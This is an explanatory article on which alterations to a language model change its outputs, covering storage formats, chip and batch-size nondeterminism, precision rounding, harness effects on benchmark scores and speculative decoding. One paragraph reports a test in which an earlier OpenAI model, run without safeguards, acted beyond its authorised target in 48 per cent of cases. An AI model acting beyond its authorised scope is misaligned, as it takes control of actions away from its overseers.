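# Which changes to an AI model alter its behaviour, and which change only its storage, hardware or sampling

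## What counts as a change in a model's behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. People keep altering these models long after training ends. Engineers convert the model's file to another format, move it to other chips or rewrite the software that runs it. Application builders add instructions and tools. Others train the model further, remove information from it, or shrink it to fit a cheaper machine. Some of these alterations leave the model's outputs exactly as they were and others change them a great deal, and it is often not possible to tell which from the name of the technique.

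The question also has a legal side. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) examines when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new one under the European Union's 2024 AI Act. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues wrote it for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, as members of a pool of 15 outside experts. The study is advice, and its editors state that it gives the writers' opinion, not the position of the Commission or the JRC editors. It focuses on behaviour, meaning what a model outputs across inputs, and sorts common alterations into three lists by whether they can affect that behaviour. Understanding the lists requires knowing the path a request takes through a model.

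### From stored weights to a finished answer

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, of which large models have billions. The weights and the architecture, the fixed plan for combining those numbers with an input, together define what the model computes. Serving software loads the weights from a file into the memory of a chip, usually a graphics processor.

When a request arrives, the software cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chip turns the tokens into numbers and runs them through layers of weights by multiplying and adding. According to slides from Stanford University, the final layer gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. These probabilities for the next token,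 given the text so far, are the model's output distribution. In an illustration from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the opening "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

At this point the model has produced only a probability distribution over possible next tokens. A separate piece of code, the sampler, picks one token from the distribution and appends it to the text, and the whole computation runs again on the longer text. After "all", the probability that the next token is "the" is 0.77.

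The sampler has settings of its own. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Temperature, *T*, divides every logit *s* before the softmax, in the formula that a University of Washington lecture gives:

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

If the four words above were the entire vocabulary, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of "all" from 44 to 58 per cent and cut that of "that" from 8 to 2 per cent, while a temperature of 2 would change them to 35 and 15 per cent. As *T* approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Nucleus sampling discards the least likely words. With a cut-off of 0.9, the sampler would keep "all", "the" and "your" and never choose "that".

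The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that feeds it prompts, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. Much of what a model receives comes from the scaffold rather than the user. Jurafsky and Martin explain that applications silently place a system prompt, which sets the model's role and tone, before the user's text. A prompt can change the answer completely without changing the weights. It changes only the context and the activations, which are the intermediate values the chip computes on the way to the logits.

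Each change acts at a particular point on this path. A new file format changes how the weights are stored. A new chip or a faster algorithm affects the arithmetic that produces the logits. Fine-tuning, unlearning, pruning and quantisation alter the weights themselves before any request arrives. Prompts change the input text, and sampling settings act on the output probabilities. Tools and scaffolds process the finished text and often send the result back as new input.

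### The three lists and their conditions

The lists below come from Pacchiardi and colleagues, who note that their list of weight changes is not exhaustive. The group names are not theirs.

| Group | Alterations | Claimed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation changes | Storage format; chip architecture and hardware, "without impacting the output"; algorithms for computing the output, such as batch size, "as long as the results are identical" | Cannot lead to substantially different behaviour or performance |
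| System-level changes | Better prompting; scaffolding and tool use; other ways of sampling, including fixed output formats, choosing among several answers, and steering the model's activations | Do not directly modify the model, though they may improve performance on some tasks |
| Weight changes | Fine-tuning (further training of some or all weights); unlearning (removing information); pruning (removing weights); quantisation (storing weights at lower numerical precision) | Affect the model's behaviour and performance |

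The claim that implementation changes do not alter behaviour is true because of the conditions attached to it. A new chip that does not affect the output does not affect behaviour either, but an engineer who moves a model to another chip still has to find out whether the output is affected. The list attaches no condition to storage format, and it should, because a format that keeps fewer digits of each weight is a form of quantisation and belongs among the weight changes. Elsewhere, the study also requires that a more efficient algorithm keep "a similar pace" of interaction with people or the environment. This is sensible because a system that answers faster can take more steps before a deadline, even if each answer is the same.

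Batch size, the number of users' requests a server processes at once, shows why the study's condition matters. Mathematically, one user's result should not depend on the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that it does. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A different batch size can lead the chip to split up its sums differently. When the company's engineers multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, the two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The difference was so large because their inputs produce huge positive and negative products that nearly cancel, so rounding errors make up much of what remains. But the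 same mechanism operates in normal use, and Thinking Machines names it as the main reason nearly all hosted models can answer the same question differently even at temperature zero. So a change in batch size, which the study gives as an example of a harmless alteration, fails the study's own condition on most servers, at least if "identical" is read strictly.

The claim about system-level changes concerns only the model, so it depends on where the model ends and the rest of the system begins. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) criticise Pacchiardi and colleagues for trying to measure modifications of a model without specifying what the model is. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts.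 By this definition, the temperature setting, the system prompt and a database of documents for the model to consult are outside the model, while a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trained weights that developers attach to a frozen model, is part of it. Filters on inputs and outputs are less clear, and Sun and colleagues count them as part of a model only in some cases, where they contain trained parameters. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act makes the same broad distinction, describing models as essential components of AI systems that do not constitute systems on their own.

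Pacchiardi and colleagues apply a boundary of this kind in passing. They argue that a chatbot that remembers a user's preferences across conversations has not changed its model, because the remembered facts are just more input. They concede in a footnote that the system may have adapted.

A product's performance can therefore change greatly while the model's weights stay the same. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an example from September 2026. GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's flagship model, and ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The testers ran Astra in two harnesses. The first carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the second preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the first harness and 98.6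 per cent in the second. At the low setting, the scores were 17.5 and 98.0 per cent.

Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) argue in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* that sorting techniques on a single dimension forces ambiguous placements. For instance, writing a prompt and retrieving documents both alter the context, but either may last for a single request or form part of a permanent production set-up. They instead describe 48 techniques along six dimensions, including what changes, how long the change lasts and how much of the model it affects. Their objection is fair, but their scheme does not replace the JRC lists because it excludes output filters and low-level optimisations, and the question of identical results is most pressing for the optimisations.

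The study attaches no conditions to weight changes, but their effects on behaviour differ in degree. A single small step of fine-tuning changes the weights, yet it may shift every probability only in the fourth decimal place and alter no answer that a tester would see. Whether that counts as a change in behaviour depends on how similar two models must be to count as the same.

### Four standards of sameness

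The strictest standard requires every number in the computation to match to the last binary digit. This is attainable, as Thinking Machines showed by repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip with the same data and getting bitwise equal results each time.

The next criterion is an identical output distribution, which requires the same probabilities for every possible context but not the same bits. In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", suppose an altered copy computes every logit exactly 1 higher than the original. The softmax cancels the extra amount, so in exact arithmetic the probabilities are still 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The copy therefore meets this criterion even though its logits are not bit-identical to the original's. Two runs may still print different words because the sampler draws at random, so a tester can't use that difference to judge whether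 the models differ.

A looser standard requires only that no difference be detectable on a test set. Suppose that the copy now gives "all" 0.43 and "the" 0.34. Greedy decoding still prints "all". With random sampling, a tester counting how often "all" appears would need about 38,500 draws from each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5 per cent significance level. After a hundred draws, the tester will most likely report no difference, which is an accurate report of the test even though the two distributions differ. The result also depends on the baseline variation, which is how much results differ when someone retests the unchanged model under the same nominal settings. The larger this variation, the larger the change that can go undetected.

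The loosest standard requires a model to keep the same capability profile, which records how difficult a task it can manage in each of several broad areas. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* uses four: picking out the relevant details in a text, understanding and composing language, forming and learning abstract concepts, and reasoning with logic and numbers. Suppose a test has 100 sentences to complete, all equally hard. The original model gets the first 80 right and the altered copy gets the last 80 right. The profile is the same for both, even though 40 answers have switched between right and wrong.

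Pacchiardi and colleagues favour this loosest standard for deciding whether a general-purpose model has become a new one, because they think such models matter for their breadth. They accept that a model could then improve at a few specific tasks without counting as different. They also point out that a model's profile can change even when its answers barely do. A copy might answer exactly as the original does up to some level of difficulty and then do far better at the next level. If the test contains few questions that hard, the answers will look almost the same despite the large change in profile. Passing a test set therefore does not guarantee an unchanged profile, even though it looks like the more demanding standard.

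### What a model can do and what it tends to do

This comparison measures a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do when it attempts a task. It omits propensities, meaning what the model tends to do when it has several options. These include whether it refuses a dangerous request, flatters the user or stays within its instructions. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities may stay the same while propensities, and hence risk, change. They suggest adding a propensity profile to the comparison but leave that to future work. The omission is serious for safety, because an altered copy that solves the same share of problems but no longer refuses harmful requests would be classed as unchanged.

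Propensity needs a different sort of test, because scores for correct answers do not reveal it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation that sets a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it is authorised to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they compare two different models, so they do not measure the effect of any single change.

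System-level changes can also shift propensities. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. According to Sun and colleagues, the defendants argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in the model. The court attributed the app's regular, large-scale production of such content to the developers' own choices, including changes to the system prompt and safety constraints. The developers had shaped the app's tendency to use a capability the model already had, without modifying the model.

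### Results from one configuration, decisions about another

Evaluators care about these changes because they test a model in one configuration and other people rely on the result for another. A configuration is everything someone must keep the same to repeat a test: the weights and their numerical precision, the hardware and serving software, the sampling settings, the prompt, the tools and the safeguards. A laboratory may test a model at full precision with its own filters, while a customer runs a compressed copy with a different system prompt and no filters. The laboratory's safety result applies to the customer's copy only if none of these differences would change it.

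A model's benchmark score can change substantially when only the test harness changes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew long. The score rose to 38.3 per cent when the harness kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but it reasonably argues that this score better reflects real use because its own products use those settings. ARC Prize wants a plain harness that treats every developer's model alike. Both measurements can be sound, since the first tests the model under common conditions and the second tests it as OpenAI deploys it.

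Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other can mislead readers about the models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a comparison that spread widely after Astra's release, 99.9 per cent for Astra against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the harness with OpenAI's memory features and Sol's from the standard one, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage gave both scores without mentioning the difference. In the standard harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which cuts the gap from 92 percentage points to 55.

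## Can a new file format or a different chip change what a model says?

A model file stores the weights as numbers in named blocks, called tensors, with an index that records each block's name, shape and number format. Converting the file can mean copying the same numbers into another layout, which leaves the model unchanged. It can also mean writing the numbers in a shorter number format, which rounds them and produces a model with slightly different weights. Some tools do both in one command, so the name of the file format does not show whether the weights were rounded.

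### Repackaging the same numbers

Safetensors, a common format for sharing models, holds little more than the index and the raw bits of each tensor. GGUF, which the llama.cpp program reads, also stores the tokenizer and other settings in the same file. If a converter moves 16-bit weights from safetensors to GGUF and keeps their number format, the chip computes with the same numbers. But people often use GGUF for weights cut to 8 or 4 bits, and then the conversion also quantises the weights.

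Lossless compression also keeps every number. The weights of a trained model cluster in a narrow range of magnitudes, so DFloat11, one such method, gives common magnitudes short codes and rare ones longer codes, much as a zip file does with letters. This reduces a 16-bit weight to about 11 bits on average. The software rebuilds the exact 16 bits before each multiplication, which adds decompression time.

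An engineer can check a repackaging by comparing the tensors bit for bit before and after. Barmina, Pirchert and colleagues (2026), in *BRAINSURGERY*, did this with a tool for editing model files. They took ten models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, renamed the tensors and then restored the old names. Every tensor was unchanged. On 70 prompts, the logits were identical before and after, and greedy decoding produced the same 32 tokens each time. Any correct tool would almost certainly give this result, so the test is evidence about this tool and not about other converters. The tool can still leave damaged files if a save doesn't finish. Interrupting it halfway through a save left one piece of the model on disk without an index. When a save failed while overwriting an existing model, the old files stayed in place with a new piece among them.

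Other converters have altered the model's weights. Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023), in *DeltaNN*, moved three image classifiers between four frameworks, the software libraries used to define and run networks. Of 36 conversions, 11 crashed and 15 ran but gave some images a different label. In 11 of those 15, more than 35 per cent of the labels changed, and in one case all of them did. The team traced one of the milder faults, which affected 4 per cent of labels, and found that the converter had shifted the weights by 0.0003 on average and 0.011 at most, when it should have copied them unchanged. Restoring the original weights removed the disagreement. These classifiers and converters are old, and their failure rate does not show how often current tools for language models fail. Comparing the weights before and after conversion is still a useful check, and it would have caught that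 fault without running any test images.

### Rounding to a shorter number format

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, the exponent sets the magnitude and the mantissa holds the digits. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give finer steps.

| Format | Total bits | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Next number above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
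| FP32 | 32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 1.00000012 |
| FP16 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1.00098 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 1.0078 |

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which FP32 stores as about 1.00012004 and both FP16 and BF16 store as 1.

Converting a model's weights from 16 bits to 32 loses nothing, because FP32 can represent every FP16 and BF16 value, but converting from 32 to 16 rounds every weight that used the extra digits. Converting between the two 16-bit formats can lose information in either direction, because BF16 has three fewer mantissa bits than FP16, while FP16 has a much narrower range. FP16 cannot represent numbers above 65,504, and it rounds anything well below 0.00000006 to zero. Many developers publish their weights in BF16, and keeping those weights in BF16 involves no rounding.

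A second experiment by Barmina and colleagues shows that very little rounding can change a text. They multiplied weights in four Pythia models by 0.5 and then by 2, which in exact arithmetic restores the original values. In FP32, nothing changed. In FP16, 146 of the 544 tensors in the 12-billion-parameter model changed, as did 21 of the 70 texts it generated by greedy decoding. Halving a binary number normally just lowers its exponent by one, and FP16 loses a digit only when the number is already near the bottom of its range, so the rounding must have affected only the very smallest weights. Broader measures changed little. The altered model chose the same option on 57 of 60 multiple-choice questions, and its perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to a given text, increased by 0.2 per cent.

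Rounding FP32 weights to BF16 is therefore a weight change, even though it is routine. Every later answer comes from the same rounded weights, so repeating a test many times does not average out the rounding error.

### The tokenizer and the chat template

Model weights usually come with a tokenizer file, which lists the tokens and gives each a number, and a chat template, a short script that wraps a user's message in the role markers and standing text used in training. If a conversion drops a special token, splits words by another rule or leaves out part of the template, the model receives different input for the same message. The weights are intact, so comparing tensors will not reveal the fault. Barmina and colleagues note that their tool does not preserve either the accompanying files or custom notes in the safetensors header. They used each model's own tokenizer for their behaviour tests.

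A template can make test results misleading even without a file conversion. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested whether a model gives the same outputs on different types of graphics processor (GPU). The template of Llama 3.2, one of the models tested, writes a date into the system prompt. When a series of tests ran past midnight, supposedly identical runs had different prompts, and the rate of disagreement between GPUs rose by up to 37.6 per cent where there would otherwise have been none. Anyone looking only at the outputs would have attributed the disagreement to the GPUs. The team used a fixed date for all the results it reports.

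### How a rounding error becomes a different sentence

A logit is a sum of thousands of products, and the order of addition can change the result because of rounding. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. BF16 has no values between 1 and 1.0078, so it rounds anything between 1 and about 1.0039 down to 1. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1. FP32 gives the same answer in both orders here, but order can also change sums in FP32 and longer formats. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 shuffled orders in 64-bit arithmetic and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

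Chips add numbers in different orders because some have more cores than others and because the software picks whichever routine runs fastest on each chip. Splitting a model over four GPUs instead of two also changes how the sums are divided.

Small numerical differences usually don't change the text. If the top token has a probability of 0.99, a small error in its logit leaves it on top. The text can change when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91, while another run of the same prompt gave "have" 46.65 and "know" 46.64. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each. BF16 is coarse enough that rounding could explain the gap in the first run. Between 16 and 32, its values are 0.125 apart, and a logit lead of 0.125 makes a token *e*^0.125 ≈ 1.13 times as probable as its rival, which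 is the ratio of 49.75 to 43.91. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step would have been enough to create or remove the lead.

Once the two runs differ by a word, each continues from different text, and their outputs diverge further. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All the runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are correct.

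### Four models in twelve configurations

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects benchmark scores in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and two were ordinary chat models. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They ran all 12 in each of the three number formats. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME'24 (from a 2024 American competition) and MATH500.

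| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The small size of the test explains much of the often-quoted 9.15-point figure. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.33 points and 9.15 points is fewer than three answers. Tossing a fair coin for each problem would give a standard deviation of 9.1 points. The same model in the same configurations varied by 1.04 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems. The 9.15 estimate is also rough because it rests on 12 scores. The standard deviation was 3.33 points among the runs on two L40S chips and 13.47 among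 those on four, with only three scores in each group.

The texts varied far more than the scores. In BF16, the model with the 9.15 figure gave differing outputs on every AIME problem, first diverging after about 46 tokens on average. The standard deviation in answer length for a given problem was around 9,200 tokens. In FP32, all 12 configurations produced the same text for all 30 problems. This variation affects reasoning models most, partly because longer texts have more places where two tokens can have nearly equal probabilities.

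When each model gets only one greedy run on a 30-problem test, a lead of a few points may therefore come only from the hardware. Yuan and colleagues advise testers to sample each problem many times and report the average with error bars, or to use FP32 if they can do only one greedy run. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. As a compromise, they propose LayerCast, which stores weights in BF16 and expands each one to FP32 just before use. LayerCast uses 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of problems diverged with it.

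### Server load, not thread timing

Engineers often attribute this variation to chance timing inside the chip. A GPU runs many threads at once, and if each thread added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished, the order of addition would depend on which thread finished first. Yuan and colleagues describe the order this way, and Thinking Machines quotes their paper as an example of an explanation it considers incomplete.

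The company objected in September 2025 that the routines used to run a language model almost never let threads race like this. They combine partial sums in a fixed order, with negligible loss of speed. A server that receives the same set of requests twice will therefore return the same answers twice, but the set of requests varies. When a batch has many rows, each core of the GPU can take whole rows and do each sum from start to finish. When the batch has few rows, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and adds up the results at the end. The order of one person's sum therefore depends on how many other people are using the server, so the user sees randomness even though no step in the system is random.

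This changes the explanation for Yuan and colleagues' results but does not invalidate their measurements, because they set the batch size, GPU count and GPU type on purpose. It also changes what a tester should control. Someone who repeats a prompt on a private machine with nothing else running may get the same answer every time and conclude that the model is deterministic, but its answers will vary on a busy public server.

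To remove the effect, Thinking Machines rewrote the three kinds of routine that involve long sums so that the order of addition stays the same at every batch size, a property it calls batch invariance. The hardest of the three was attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. The usual method splits the stored entries evenly among the free cores, for example 1,000 entries into four lots of 250. The new method uses pieces of 256 however many cores are free, so 1,000 entries become three pieces of 256 and a last piece of 232.

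Before the change, the 1,000 answers about Feynman, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 distinct versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. After the change, all 1,000 were identical, but generation was slower. A smaller model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some work on the attention routine. That last time is still about 60 per cent longer than the standard software's, although the company had put little effort into optimising the new version.

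### Getting different chips to agree

Batch invariance makes a server's output repeatable, but different types of GPU can still produce different text. Cooper and colleagues measured how often this happens by running three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, using three NVIDIA GPUs with different chip designs (the A100, L40S and H100). With greedy decoding in ordinary BF16, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31 to 100 per cent of problems, depending on the model and benchmark.

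The order of addition is one cause, and rounding in NVIDIA's tensor cores is another. These units, which do most of the multiplying, round intermediate results in ways that NVIDIA has not documented and that differ between chip generations. Even a set-up labelled FP32 may run on them in a format that cuts each input to 10 mantissa bits, unless someone disables it.

LayerCast reduced the disagreement to at most 0.51 per cent of problems, and to zero in seven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. But it only shrinks the numerical differences between chips, and in a direct test of seven matrix multiplications, it never produced the same bits on all three GPUs. Cooper and colleagues built a replacement, ReproFuse, that produced identical bits for all seven. It avoids the tensor cores and uses a basic multiply-and-add instruction whose result is fixed to the last bit by an international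 standard. It also sets the order of every sum from the matrix dimensions alone, so the order is the same on every chip. With ReproFuse, the texts agreed in eleven of the twelve combinations. In the twelfth, one token differed in one problem, but the final answer was the same. That difference came from the attention routine on the H100, which ReproFuse does not replace. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. All three GPUs are made by NVIDIA, and getting chips from different makers to agree is still an open problem.

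The same team worked out why smaller errors help without ever being small enough. Across 2.6 million tokens, the gap between the top two logits was usually large, with a median between 4 and 19 depending on the model. In about 1 per cent of positions, however, it was below 0.1, and in about one in 10,000 it was below 0.001. Let *g* be this gap and Δ the amount by which a change of GPU shifts it. The chance *p* that a given token flips is then

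$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\big[P(g<|\Delta|)\big]$$

where the half reflects that only a shift towards the second token can flip the choice. The chance that a text of *L* tokens diverges somewhere is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. In BF16 the median shift was 0.063. If about 0.6 per cent of gaps are smaller than that, *p* is roughly 0.3 per cent, which gives a 27 per cent chance of divergence in a text of 100 tokens and 96 per cent in one of 1,000. With LayerCast the median shift between the A100 and the L40S was 0.000018, and the same sum for 1,000 tokens gives about 0.1 per cent. The formula's predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates, which is close for rates that ran from 0.08 to 100 per cent. Near zero, the share of exposed tokens shrinks in proportion to the error. Ten times more precision therefore means ten times fewer flips, and only exact agreement brings the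 number to zero.

### Single answers and average behaviour

A developer who moves a model to new chips usually cares more about whether its answers get worse overall than about whether any one answer changes. There is less evidence on this. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) compared token probabilities instead of text. They ran four models in BF16 on three NVIDIA GPUs and on Huawei's Ascend 910, 50 times for each setting, and filled each batch with other questions drawn at random from the same collection as the test questions. For about 90 per cent of the recorded probabilities, the highest and lowest values across the 50 runs were less than 0.01 per cent apart. For about 1 per cent, the range reached 5 per cent. The results were similar on all four chips and in models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

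The large variations occurred where a token's probability was between 0.2 and 0.8. This follows from the softmax, because a small error δ in a logit changes that token's probability by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ, where *p* is the token's probability. That is a quarter of δ at *p* = 0.5 and about a hundredth of δ at *p* = 0.99. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step will therefore be more stable than one that often splits it between two, even if both have the same logit errors.

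Fu and colleagues conclude that this noise will probably have a noticeable effect on text at temperatures above zero. That is right for single texts, but it does not follow for averages. If a token's probability varies between 0.45 and 0.55 from run to run and averages 0.5, the sampler will still pick it half the time, as it would if the probability were fixed. The average would change only if one chip's probabilities were higher or lower overall than another's. The team measured the spread on each chip, which cannot show whether the chips differ in this way.

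Yuan and colleagues tested the question more directly by running the model with the 9.15-point figure at a temperature of 0.7 in six configurations, averaging 16 or 64 attempts at each AIME problem. In BF16, the standard deviation between configurations was 1.72 points with 16 attempts and 0.37 with 64. In FP32, it was 1.18 and 0.74, so the more precise format varied more with 64 attempts. Random sampling alone can account for differences of this size, since 64 coin tosses for each of 30 problems would give a standard deviation of 1.1 points. These results don't suggest that any configuration makes the model better at mathematics than another, though a real difference of half a point could easily have gone unnoticed.

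Cooper and colleagues compared accuracy only between their two FP32 methods. One model scored the same with both methods, and another's scores differed by one or two problems per benchmark. The researchers did not report whether accuracy in ordinary BF16 changes from one GPU to the next.

Averages may stay the same, because rounding to the nearest value pushes about as many results up as down. Tensor cores, however, cut off extra digits in their internal sums, which always moves a number towards zero. It is unknown whether these errors add up to a change in behaviour. None of these experiments tested refusals, flattery or any other propensity, and all of them involved software that worked as intended. A fault that appears only on one kind of chip can lower overall quality, as one did on some of Anthropic's servers in 2025.

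Small numerical differences can also do lasting damage when they feed back into training, because they alter the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's answers and another updates the weights based on how good those answers were. The method assumes that both programs assign the same probabilities to the same text. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with the usual mismatch between the two, which was far too small to affect a benchmark average, and the model's reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the company corrected for the mismatch, and also when it made the two programs compute exactly the same probabilities.

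## Do faster ways of running a model give the same answers?

Engineers also speed up a model by changing the algorithm that produces its tokens, without changing the weights or the chip. Some fast algorithms do the same calculations in a different order, so only rounding can change the result. Speculative decoding may produce a different text from ordinary decoding, but it draws that text from the same output distribution. Other algorithms skip some of the calculations, which changes the output distribution even in exact arithmetic.

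### The same sums in another order

In the attention step, a model computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each of them a list of numbers. It compares the newest token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the results into proportions with a softmax, and adds up the values in those proportions:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

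Here *d* is the length of a key. A token's key and value do not depend on later tokens, so a server can store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. FlashAttention, another common speed-up, works through the keys in blocks and keeps running totals, so the chip doesn't have to write out the full table of comparisons. In exact arithmetic, both methods give the same result as the slow calculation.

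Faster ways of running a model can give different answers because they round differently on real chips. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026) compared several standard ways of serving Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with plain one-token-at-a-time generation, using BF16 and greedy decoding on 150 prompts. Padding each prompt with filler to a multiple of 64 tokens changed 68 per cent of the 128-token texts, although a mask keeps the filler out of the attention sums. Running four prompts together changed 69 per cent. Repeating the plain method on 60 prompts changed none. The texts first diverged only where the top two logits were nearly tied, at most 0.375 apart.

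Larger differences can appear between inference engines, the programs that load and serve a model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026) compared five engines with the same weights and hardware and found that the largest gap in benchmark scores was 16.6 percentage points. Rounding moved scores on the 500-problem test in the previous section by only about one point, so a gap this large is a reason to look for a fault.

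### Speculative decoding

To produce one token, a chip has to read all of a model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Checking several tokens in one pass therefore takes little more time than producing one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, use this spare capacity as follows:

1. A small draft model writes a few tokens, and the software records the probability *q* that it gave each one.
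2. The large model processes the whole draft in a single pass, which yields its own probability *p* for each token.
3. Working from left to right, the software accepts each token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the positive part of *p* − *q*, rescaled to add up to 1. If it accepts the entire draft, it draws one more token from the large model's distribution.

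Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The large model gives them probabilities *p* = (0.6, 0.4), and the draft model gives them *q* = (0.8, 0.2). The draft model proposes the first token 80 per cent of the time, and the software accepts it with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the first token is output 60 per cent of the time. The draft model proposes the second token the other 20 per cent of the time, and the software always accepts it because 0.4/0.2 is more than 1. In the remaining 20 per cent of cases, the software rejects the first token and has to replace it. The positive part of *p* − *q* = (−0.2, 0.2) is (0, 0.2), which rescales to (0, 1), so the replacement is always the second token. The second token's total probability is therefore 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the output distribution is (0.6, 0.4), which equals *p*.

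The same bookkeeping works for any vocabulary. A token comes out by acceptance with probability min(*p*, *q*), and the replacement step adds exactly what is missing:

$$\min(p,q) + \max(0,\,p-q) = p$$

The guarantee therefore holds for any draft model. A poor one only makes generation slower, because the software accepts fewer of its tokens. If the software accepts each token with probability 0.8 and the draft is five tokens long, one pass of the large model yields 3.69 tokens on average. Leviathan and colleagues made an 11-billion-parameter model two to three times as fast this way.

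With random sampling, a single answer may differ from the one ordinary decoding would have given, because the software uses random numbers differently. Only the frequencies over many answers should match. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) made this comparison with about 9,200 tokens from each method at temperature 1 and found no detectable difference. A sample of that size would expose a badly wrong acceptance rule but could easily miss a shift of one percentage point in a token's probability.

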